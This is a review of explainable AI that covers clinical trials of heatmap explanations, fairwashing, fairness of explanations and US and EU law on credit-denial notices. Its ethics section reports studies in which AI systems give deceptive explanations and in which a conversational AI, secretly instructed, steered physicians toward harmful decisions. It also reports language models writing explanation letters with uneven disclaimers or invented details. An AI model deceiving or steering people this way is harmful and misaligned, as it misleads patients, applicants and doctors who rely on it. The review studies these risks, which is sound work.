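The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious faults and disregard the predictions.

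Explanations mostly did not make up for the loss caused by the biased models. Participants who saw explanations with the biased models did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2, so the true effect could easily be zero. Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered only part of the 11.3-point loss. Without explanations, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that participants more often attributed the patient's condition to a disease that was not responsible.

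The trial comes close to testing a case that Ferrario and Loi imagined, in which a dermatologist rejects a prediction because the heatmap highlights pixels far from the lesion. Their example depends on the doctor drawing the right conclusion from a strange heatmap. Jabbour accounts for the trial's result by arguing that clinicians have to understand both what the explanation communicates and how to interpret it. A highlighted bone looks odd only to someone who knows that the heatmap is supposed to show the evidence for pneumonia and stops to check whether it does.

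The trial does not show that explanations worsened the effect of biased AI, since the drop was 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them. Afroogh and colleagues cite the first figure without the second, so a reader could take the explanations to be the cause of the drop. The trial also does not establish that explanations helped with the standard model. The gains were 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 points without them, a difference that is small compared with their uncertainty.

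The results also suggest that, without explanations, the AI would become harmful overall if more than about one case in five came from a biased model, since the gains and losses nearly cancel out at that point (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). This is only a rough guide because participants took a web survey instead of treating patients, and hospital models may have less extreme faults.

### Where explanations helped

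Explanations had a clearer benefit in a trial on bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from 10 countries each reviewed 50 head CT scans three times, in separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on the more difficult scans that showed bleeding.

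Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) summarizes results later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right in 80% of cases. When it gave correct advice with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a doctor who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The odds ratio combines the effect of the prediction with that of the annotation, so it overstates what the annotation adds. It also excludes wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations increased over-reliance.

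Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance in this study, but each participant saw 40 cases with correct advice and only 10 with wrong advice. Someone who rejected a quarter of the correct advice and followed a quarter of the wrong advice would have made four times as many mistakes from under-reliance as from over-reliance. The balance could be different for a less accurate model, or in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

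An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), tested annotations by giving doctors chest X-rays, always with the correct diagnosis. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors, while radiologists improved only slightly. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could detect a fall in under-reliance but not a rise in over-reliance. Uninformative annotations that made the doctors more willing to follow the AI might have produced the same gain.

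Other explanations have added little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction with a saliency map | 88.5% |

The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point improvement from the saliency map was not. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey of 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM heatmaps high ratings for trust and understandability, but it did not test whether the heatmaps improved their diagnoses.

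Differences between users may explain some of the mixed results. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of skin disease, in which the benefits and risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise. This fits the X-ray experiment, where annotations most helped the doctors who had the most to learn from them. Those doctors may also be the least able to notice when an annotation is wrong. A developer who tests a tool only on specialists, or only with correct advice, could therefore miss its main danger.

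### Telling people where the system fails

A different approach is to tell people how reliable the AI is in a particular case, without explaining how it reached its answer. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. Decisions improved when participants received information about the system's performance on similar earlier cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy, which the researchers describe as the most common approach in practice. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

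Suppose a system for reading scans is right 90% of the time overall, but only 11 times out of 20 on patients with a metal implant. A doctor who knows only the overall figure has a good reason to follow the system even for patients with implants. A doctor who also knows the figure for similar patients can see when to look more closely. This second figure is also useful when the system is confident for bad reasons, because a confidence score doesn't reveal that problem.

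Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this to suggest that people learn how far to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because people's reports of their own understanding can be wrong and the study compared ways of communicating performance. Still, researchers who had asked only about understanding would have missed the improvement in decisions.

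Showing the model's uncertainty about each prediction has had a smaller effect. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made predictions from three datasets, including one on credit applicants. They were more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw its uncertainty, though this second improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Their confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty, so they could better judge which of their own answers to doubt.

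The same approach could make explanations more transparent. If tests showed that a heatmap method usually picked out the features a model used on clear scans but often failed on blurry ones, the software could display a warning with each blurry scan. Faithfulness measures would have to be reliable enough to support such warnings, and the conflicts between them show that they often are not yet.

### When an explanation improves judgment

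The experiments make more sense if an explanation helps people judge an answer only when it gives them something to check and the check tends to give different results for right and wrong answers. For example, if an AI marks a suspected bleed on a CT scan, a radiologist can look there and see whether it is blood or normal tissue. This is quicker than searching the whole scan and requires no knowledge of the model. But if the AI has missed a bleed, there may be no mark to check, and the radiologist still has to search.

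The heatmaps in the trial with biased AI also differed between good and bad predictions, but participants had to work out what a highlighted bone implied about the model. Training might help them do this, although the trial did not test it. A doctor can easily check the true description of a cloudy lung, but the description is true whether or not the patient has pneumonia, so checking it doesn't help the doctor judge the diagnosis. A placebo explanation contains nothing to check, so any trust it produces is unrelated to the quality of the answer.

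As the invented example showed, an explanation that only raises doctors' confidence in the AI can still improve results while the AI is usually right. A hospital may notice fewer mistakes after introducing one. But if the model's accuracy falls because the hospital replaces its scanner or begins treating a different group of patients, the doctors will keep following the model and make more mistakes.

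## Ethical soundness: honesty, fairness and the interests of the recipient

An explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to understand and still wrong someone. To be ethically sound, it must also meet four conditions:

- It does not deceive the recipient, even through a selection of true reasons.
- Its quality does not depend on which group the recipient belongs to.
- It helps the recipient contest or change the decision.
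- It does not expose other people's data.

### Deceiving with true reasons

An explanation is deceptive if its provider words or selects it to make the recipient believe something the provider knows is false, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the lender in the loan example discovers that it has recorded card utilization wrongly for many applicants, and that correcting the files would be expensive. It can justify using either of the two reference applicants in that example, and it picks the original one because the notice then lists past delinquency and recent inquiries but not utilization.

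The Shapley values are exact and the same on every run, and the applicant understands both reasons. The notice is still deceptive because the lender chose it so that the applicant would see no need to check the utilization entry.

Intent is not always this clear. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that explainable AI research provides ideal conditions for deceptive explanations to arise. For example, a developer who tries several wordings and keeps the one users like best may end up with a misleading notice without deciding to mislead anyone.

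### When the provider and the recipient want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. The context is cooperative when a company builds a skin cancer tool for doctors, because both want informative explanations. It is adversarial when a bank declines a loan. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. It may also never deal with the applicant again, in which case a misleading explanation would do the bank little harm.

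Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation helps someone contest or reverse a decision only if it is correct. But a complicated model, they say, has no single true reason for its output, so many explanations are equally defensible. The provider selects among them by choosing the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

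An outside examiner can check whether an explanation matches the model only by running the model, and an examiner who can run it can test it for discrimination directly, without needing the explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are trivial or harmful in adversarial contexts, because they can make an arbitrary choice look objective.

This is a strong argument against letting the provider choose freely, but a weaker one against explanations in general. An examiner's tests might show that a bank treats women and men alike, but they would not tell one applicant that paying down a card would have been enough for approval. The bank's and the applicant's interests also partly overlap, because a bank loses business when it declines someone who would have repaid. A regulator could remove some of the bank's discretion by fixing the method and the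 reference in advance, but the bank would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues expected simple, readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing such models in an adversarial setting.

### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed that a simple set of rules can agree with an unfair model in most cases and still look much fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often they receive the favorable prediction. On US census data, the difference between men and women was 13 percentage points for a model that predicted who had a high income, but only 5.8 points for rules that agreed with the model for 90.8% of people. The rules were less convincing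 on criminal records, where they agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model on all four datasets tested. These explanations agreed with the model in more than 81% of cases on criminal records and more than 90% on the other three datasets. They agreed with it about as often for new people, so an auditor could not expose them just by checking more cases.

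High agreement between an explanation and a model does not rule out fairwashing. In an invented example, a lender's model and a simple explanation of it each sort 1,000 men and 1,000 women into approvals and denials.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 600 | 400 | 20 points |
| Explanation | 550 | 450 | 10 points |

Errors about only 50 men and 50 women are enough to produce these figures. The explanation then agrees with the model 95% of the time but shows half the real gap. Comparing agreement rates for men and women would not reveal the problem either, because both are 95%. The errors do differ in direction, since all 50 about men are false denials and all 50 about women are false approvals.

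Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) that the direction of the errors determines how far the explanation misstates the gap. If a false approval counts as +1 and a false denial as −1, the average error is −5 points for men and +5 for women. The difference is −10 points, exactly the amount by which the explanation understates the gap.

An auditor who can run the model can measure the 20-point gap directly. Aïvodji and colleagues also propose estimating the risk of fairwashing from the range of unfairness among all simple explanations that match a model well. In the example, explanations with 95% agreement could show any gap from 10 to 30 points, so a lender's report of a 10-point gap is very little evidence that its model is fair.

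### What deception does to beliefs and decisions

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how explanations affect people's belief in an AI system's wrong answers. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of each verdict, written by GPT-3, a language model now many generations old.

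A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants who said they knew a lot about the topic were more likely to believe a false headline when the AI system argued for it.

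Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. This result is less secure because the researchers had not preregistered the comparison, and the scale may have left more room for deceptive explanations to change ratings. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3 after a deceptive one. The results above come from the headlines, not the trivia items. One of the published trivia examples has the wrong answer key. It counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

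Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognize bad logic. This training would help against weak arguments, but not against the lender's notice, which contains no bad logic.

Professional expertise is not a reliable defense either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on cases in that field with help from a conversational AI system. The researchers had secretly instructed the system to steer the physicians toward correct options in some cases and harmful ones in others.

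| | System steered toward correct options | System steered toward harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions under harmful steering, 141 reported nothing unusual about the system. Only two physicians in the study reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

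The experiment tested steering through a whole conversation, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. It also compared a harmful system with a helpful one instead of with physicians working alone, so part of the fall in correct decisions may come from losing good advice. The result is still a serious problem for any plan that relies on doctors to notice deception during the conversation. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test and certify a system's performance instead of trusting post-hoc explanations. The physicians' results suggest that this testing should be separate from the system's everyday use.

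### Explanations that serve some groups better

A set of explanations can treat people unequally even when each explanation is accurate. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports an example in letters that language models wrote to explain unfavorable decisions. Each model received a person's three largest Shapley values and the rest of their file. The researchers tested five models on 100 people from each of four datasets covering credit, employment and education.

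Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most faithful of the five models at describing whether a factor had counted for or against someone, getting this right 98.6% of the time. But when it wrote to rejected law school applicants, it sometimes added that race and gender had played no role in the decision. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, their rate fell to 10%.

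The disclaimer took up space in letters limited to 250 words. When the model was given applicants' race, its letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the facts outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when it was not. Only three such facts were available, so this is a drop from about 0.8 to 0.4 facts per letter. The loss is small for each person, but it falls mainly on non-white applicants. The disclaimer may also reassure people too much, because even without race as an input, the decision model could have used other facts correlated with race.

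Less faithful models caused a different kind of inequality. In data on employees who would be denied a promotion, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor. GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason for the denial in 37 of 39 cases, apparently relying on an assumption that employers want more experience. Because 53% of women but only 26% of men were in this range, the model correctly stated whether the most important factor helped or hurt the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

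Older methods have similar gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of people for whom a simple explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. They compared the average with the group that had the worst explanations:

fidelity gap = average fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

The gap between groups was 21.4 percentage points when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, but only 2.0 points when it explained a logistic regression, a much simpler model. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), a study of six explanation methods, also found that gaps between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

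The majority group can receive the least faithful explanations. For a neural network that predicted income, explanation fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, yet the sex with the lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must therefore make up about two thirds of the data, which in this dataset means men.

Evidence that language models explain decisions differently depending on a person's name is weaker. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of scenarios that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group, and found significant disparities on all eight measures. However, the test measured only the size of each difference, not its direction. Two texts almost always differ a little in length or tone, so it would find a disparity even if no group did worse on average. When Veldanda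 took direction into account, only four of 25 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. For example, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians.

No single fix has closed these gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME to give more weight to the cases it got wrong, which reduced but did not eliminate the gaps on three of four datasets. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, the two most faithful models had no group differences in faithfulness, and hiding race, sex and similar attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone. But hiding them also led GPT-4o mini to replace employees' real details with invented ones more often, in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6. The researchers recommend testing each system with these attributes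 visible, hidden and swapped for another group's.

### Contesting or changing the decision

Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant, "With a longer credit history, you would have been approved." This explanation is faithful and clear, and the lender may not intend to deceive, but it is nearly useless to someone who needs a loan this year. It fails because the lender could have offered equally true and more practical advice, such as to pay down a credit card.

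An applicant who wants to contest a loan denial needs different information from one who wants to qualify later. To contest the denial, the applicant needs to know which entries in the file mattered, including those they cannot change, because any of them could be wrong. A notice that lists only factors the applicant can change might omit a delinquency that was mistakenly copied from the file of someone with a similar name. A lender that wants to support both aims may therefore have to provide two lists.

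Advice can also stop working when a lender replaces its model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for a typical applicant in the German loan data using one model, then checked them against another model that had made the same decision. Fewer than half still worked. If the model changes while an applicant is paying down a card, they may do exactly what the notice suggested and still not get the loan. The lender could prevent this by promising to honor its advice for a fixed period if nothing else in the file changes.

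In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that every group should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They found no existing measure of this. Comparing the wording or Shapley values of explanations across groups is not enough, because "pay off $2,000 of debt" is the same advice for everyone but much harder to follow on a low income.

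### Other people's data

Some explanations compare the recipient with a real person. A lender in a small town might write, "We approved an applicant with the same job as you, whose card utilization was 10% and who had never missed a payment." This explanation could be faithful, clear and useful, but if only one other person in town has that job, it also reveals private facts about a neighbor's finances to the recipient.

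A counterfactual about the applicant's own file avoids this because it uses nobody else's data. Shapley values need a reference, but it can be an invented applicant or an average of many customers. The lender should choose the reference before calculating the values, and should not go back to a real customer just because the resulting reasons look better.

### A truthful explanation of a discriminatory decision

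Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points to the risk score of every woman. Including those 4 points, one woman scores 8 points above the reference, and the cutoff is 6 points above it. Her notice reads, "We declined your application because you are a woman. A man with the same file would have been approved." Is this explanation unsound, or only the decision?

Popoola and Sheppard's central requirement counts against the explanation. They want explanations to be independent of protected attributes such as sex or race:

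P(E | x, A = a) = P(E | x, A = b)

E is the explanation, x is the set of task-relevant features, and A is the protected attribute. People with the same relevant features should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, regardless of group. The woman's notice does not meet this condition because a man with the same file would never receive it.

But the lender could pass this test without changing its model, by giving her a reason it might also give to a man. The explanation would then be false or deceptive, and she would lose her best evidence of discrimination. The requirement makes more sense as a test of the model. Popoola and Sheppard describe the underlying problem as a model that reasons differently about different groups, and a faithful explanation should reveal the difference.

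Balagopalan and colleagues discuss a better standard for explanations, called fairness preservation, which requires an explanation to look exactly as fair or unfair as the model it describes. The woman's notice meets this standard, while a fairwashed explanation does not.

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it, so the notice can say that the lender declined her because of her sex while admitting that this was unacceptable. Someone might still object that the notice is demeaning or that it presents her sex as a legitimate reason, and the wording could do harm if it implied that the lender stood by the decision. But the notice serves her interests better than any of the alternatives because it shows her what to contest. The explanation is therefore sound even though the decision is wrong. If the lender knew the decision was wrong and sent the notice without reversing it, that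 would also be wrong, but a less truthful notice would not make its conduct any better.

### Whether the fault lies in the explanation or the provider

It is reasonable to treat ethical soundness as a property of the explanation itself. The explanation is often all the recipient has, and a useless or invasive one does the same harm whatever the provider intended. Readers can also judge part of its ethics from the text. For example, someone who knows how a loan model works can tell when advice to get a longer credit history is unhelpful, and someone who lives in a small town can tell when an explanation identifies a neighbor.

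Honesty is harder to judge from the notice alone, because integrity belongs to the lender, not the text. A second lender might send the same notice about delinquency and inquiries, word for word, but have accurate files and have used the same reference applicant for years. Only the first lender has deceived anyone, because it was hiding its faulty utilization records.

Equal treatment is also a property of the practice of sending explanations, not of a single explanation. A letter that mentions only the top three facts may be adequate by itself, and it becomes evidence of unfairness only when letters to another group regularly mention more.

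The most reasonable view is that an explanation's ethical soundness depends on how a particular provider chooses and sends it and on how people rely on it. An auditor with one notice and access to the model can check whether the notice helps its recipient. Checking whether it is honest also requires records of which alternatives the provider considered and why it rejected them. Checking whether different groups are treated equally requires a large sample of notices.

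## What the law asks of explanations for automated decisions

US lenders have had to give reasons for credit denials since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks to score applicants. European law gives people a broader right to ask how an automated decision was made. Both bodies of law require explanations to be faithful, but they offer much less guidance on which of several true reasons a lender should give.

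### Reasons for a credit denial in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, a creditor that declines an application has had to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Creditors must also send this statement, called an adverse action notice, when they close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

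CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation of the notice rules, requires a creditor's stated reasons to be faithful to the decision. They must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may list only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the creditor must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A creditor would break this rule if its software printed "insufficient income" as a reason when its model does not use income.

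Regulation B includes sample forms with checklists of common reasons. A creditor does not meet its duty by ticking the closest item if that was not the factor it used, according to the warning that accompanies the forms (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations). For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

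The rules do less to ensure that applicants understand the reasons they are given. The CFPB allows a creditor to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, because the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Most people will guess that meaning, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

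The duty also applies when a person makes the final decision. If a model's score is borderline and a loan officer declines the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the model and the review. If the applicant passes the model but the officer still declines the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

### Why creditors have to give reasons

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the history of the law. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who have to explain their denials are less likely to base them on race or sex. This purpose requires faithful reasons, because a creditor could otherwise hide a discriminatory decision behind an innocent factor.

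The other purpose is to educate applicants. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which applicants benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job or too much existing debt. They can then improve their finances or correct an error in their file.

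The two purposes can call for different reasons. An investigator looking for discrimination wants to know which factors weighed most in the decision, while an applicant may care more about which correction would help. Regulation B does not rank one purpose above the other, which becomes a problem when a lender has room for only a few reasons.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the bureau told creditors that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues note that it withdrew this guidance in 2025. This was part of a larger withdrawal. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a US government page, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, and said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

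In its withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025) describes such guidance as non-binding. The National Consumer Law Center points out in its summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), that the notice does not dispute the content of any of the documents. A lender that uses a neural network has the same duty as before, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, but applicants have lost a clear official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse the lender from that duty.

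CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the regulation itself by removing the "effects test". Under that test, a lending policy that was neutral on its face could still be unlawful if it had a much worse effect on a protected group and no legitimate justification. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to CFPB. Creditors still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, or use a neutral factor as a proxy for one with the intention of helping or harming a group.

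The rule did not change the section on adverse action notices, and CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists these notices among its topics. But a faithful notice may now be less useful as evidence. Suppose a lender's notices often list "time at current address", and this factor excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. A lawyer could once have used the notices as a lead toward an effects claim under the Act. Under the new rule, the lawyer would have to show intent, which is hard if an automatic procedure picked the factor because it predicted defaults. Other laws may still help, since CFPB acknowledges that lenders remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and similar state laws.

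On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a suit challenging the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such challenge.

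### The European right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. If a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about how much this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

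heise online's *ECJ* recounts that the dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She went to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found that the agency had broken the GDPR. CJEU explains that the agency had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

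The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the Court's press release, reprinted in Lawyers Week, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used in the decision and how it used them. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula does not meet this standard. The Court suggested that a company could instead describe how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

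That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which does not require disclosing the model. The words "actually applied" also make post-hoc approximations risky. If a lender describes a simple model that imitates the one it used, the applicant can object that the lender never applied the principles it described.

Companies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. An Austrian provision generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret, and datenschutz-notizen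 reports that this provision is unlawful under EU law.

This lets someone other than the company examine the explanation, which an applicant can rarely do alone. But the authority or court would still need someone to run the model and check whether the explanation is faithful, as Bordt and colleagues pointed out.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers an organization's decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank cannot avoid the right just by having an employee make the final decision, as it might under the GDPR provision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It also does not cover most diagnostic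 software, which the Act usually classifies as high-risk under its rules for medical devices.

The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain could turn out to be modest. A bank might argue that it complies by stating that a risk score was decisive and listing the main facts it considered, without explaining how the model turned those facts into a score. Courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

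It is also unclear when people can start using the right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but if the definition of a high-risk system does not apply yet, a lender can argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any system. Someone denied a loan in 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

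### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

A lender that wants to comply still has to get from a complicated model to a short list of reasons. Nair and colleagues designed their procedure at Wells Fargo for this purpose, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has five steps:

1. Express the declined applicant's predicted risk in log-odds.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or invented, as the reference.
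3. Combine factors that measure nearly the same thing into groups.
4. Divide the gap between the two scores among the groups, using Shapley values.
5. List the groups with the largest values as the principal reasons.

A test of the method used simulated data on ten factors for 50,000 credit card customers. A neural network declined anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One declined applicant had a predicted probability of 85.8%. The results show why the method needs its third step.

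| Factor | Share of the gap, factors kept separate | Share of the gap, similar factors combined |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts past due, last 12 months | 31.3% | 75.7% for all three past-due factors |
| Amount currently past due | 28.9% | |
| Accounts past due, last 6 months | 16.6% | |
| Age of oldest credit account | 26.5% | 30.2% |

Without grouping, a two-reason notice would list accounts past due and the amount past due, which is nearly the same reason twice. With grouping, the second reason becomes the short credit history. (The two combined shares add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favor.)

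Grouping has drawbacks. It raised the share for credit history from 26.5% to 30.2%, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* explains that the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so a lender cannot get the group values by adding up the output of ordinary SHAP software.

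Nair and colleagues also argue that credit models should be monotone, meaning that if experts expect a factor to raise risk, more of it should never lower the predicted risk. Otherwise a lender might have to tell an applicant that they had too few late payments. The restriction did not hurt accuracy in their test. On new data, the monotone network gave a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unrestricted network. Regulation B does not require models to be monotone or to have sensible reasons, but lenders must disclose the real reason even if it is strange.

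### Which approved applicant to compare with

The second step, choosing the reference, can change the whole notice. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, and they suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the declined applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. They caution that this option relies on an estimated line between approval and denial, and that a lender may find it hard to explain to customers why each has a different reference.

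The CFPB does not require any one method for choosing which factors to list, but it describes two acceptable ones for scoring systems that give each factor its own points. In the first, the creditor lists the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. An invented scorecard, on which more points are better, shows how the two methods can differ.

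| Factor | Declined applicant | Average, just above passing | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Card utilization | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Delinquency | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on utilization (20 points) and delinquency (15). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfalls are in credit history (30) and utilization (15). A notice giving either pair of reasons would be lawful, and any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

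Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference near the cutoff. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender declined the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the bureau's two methods makes that comparison, which also serves the educational purpose by showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues used a reference with a 1.6% probability of default in their illustration, far below the 25% cutoff.

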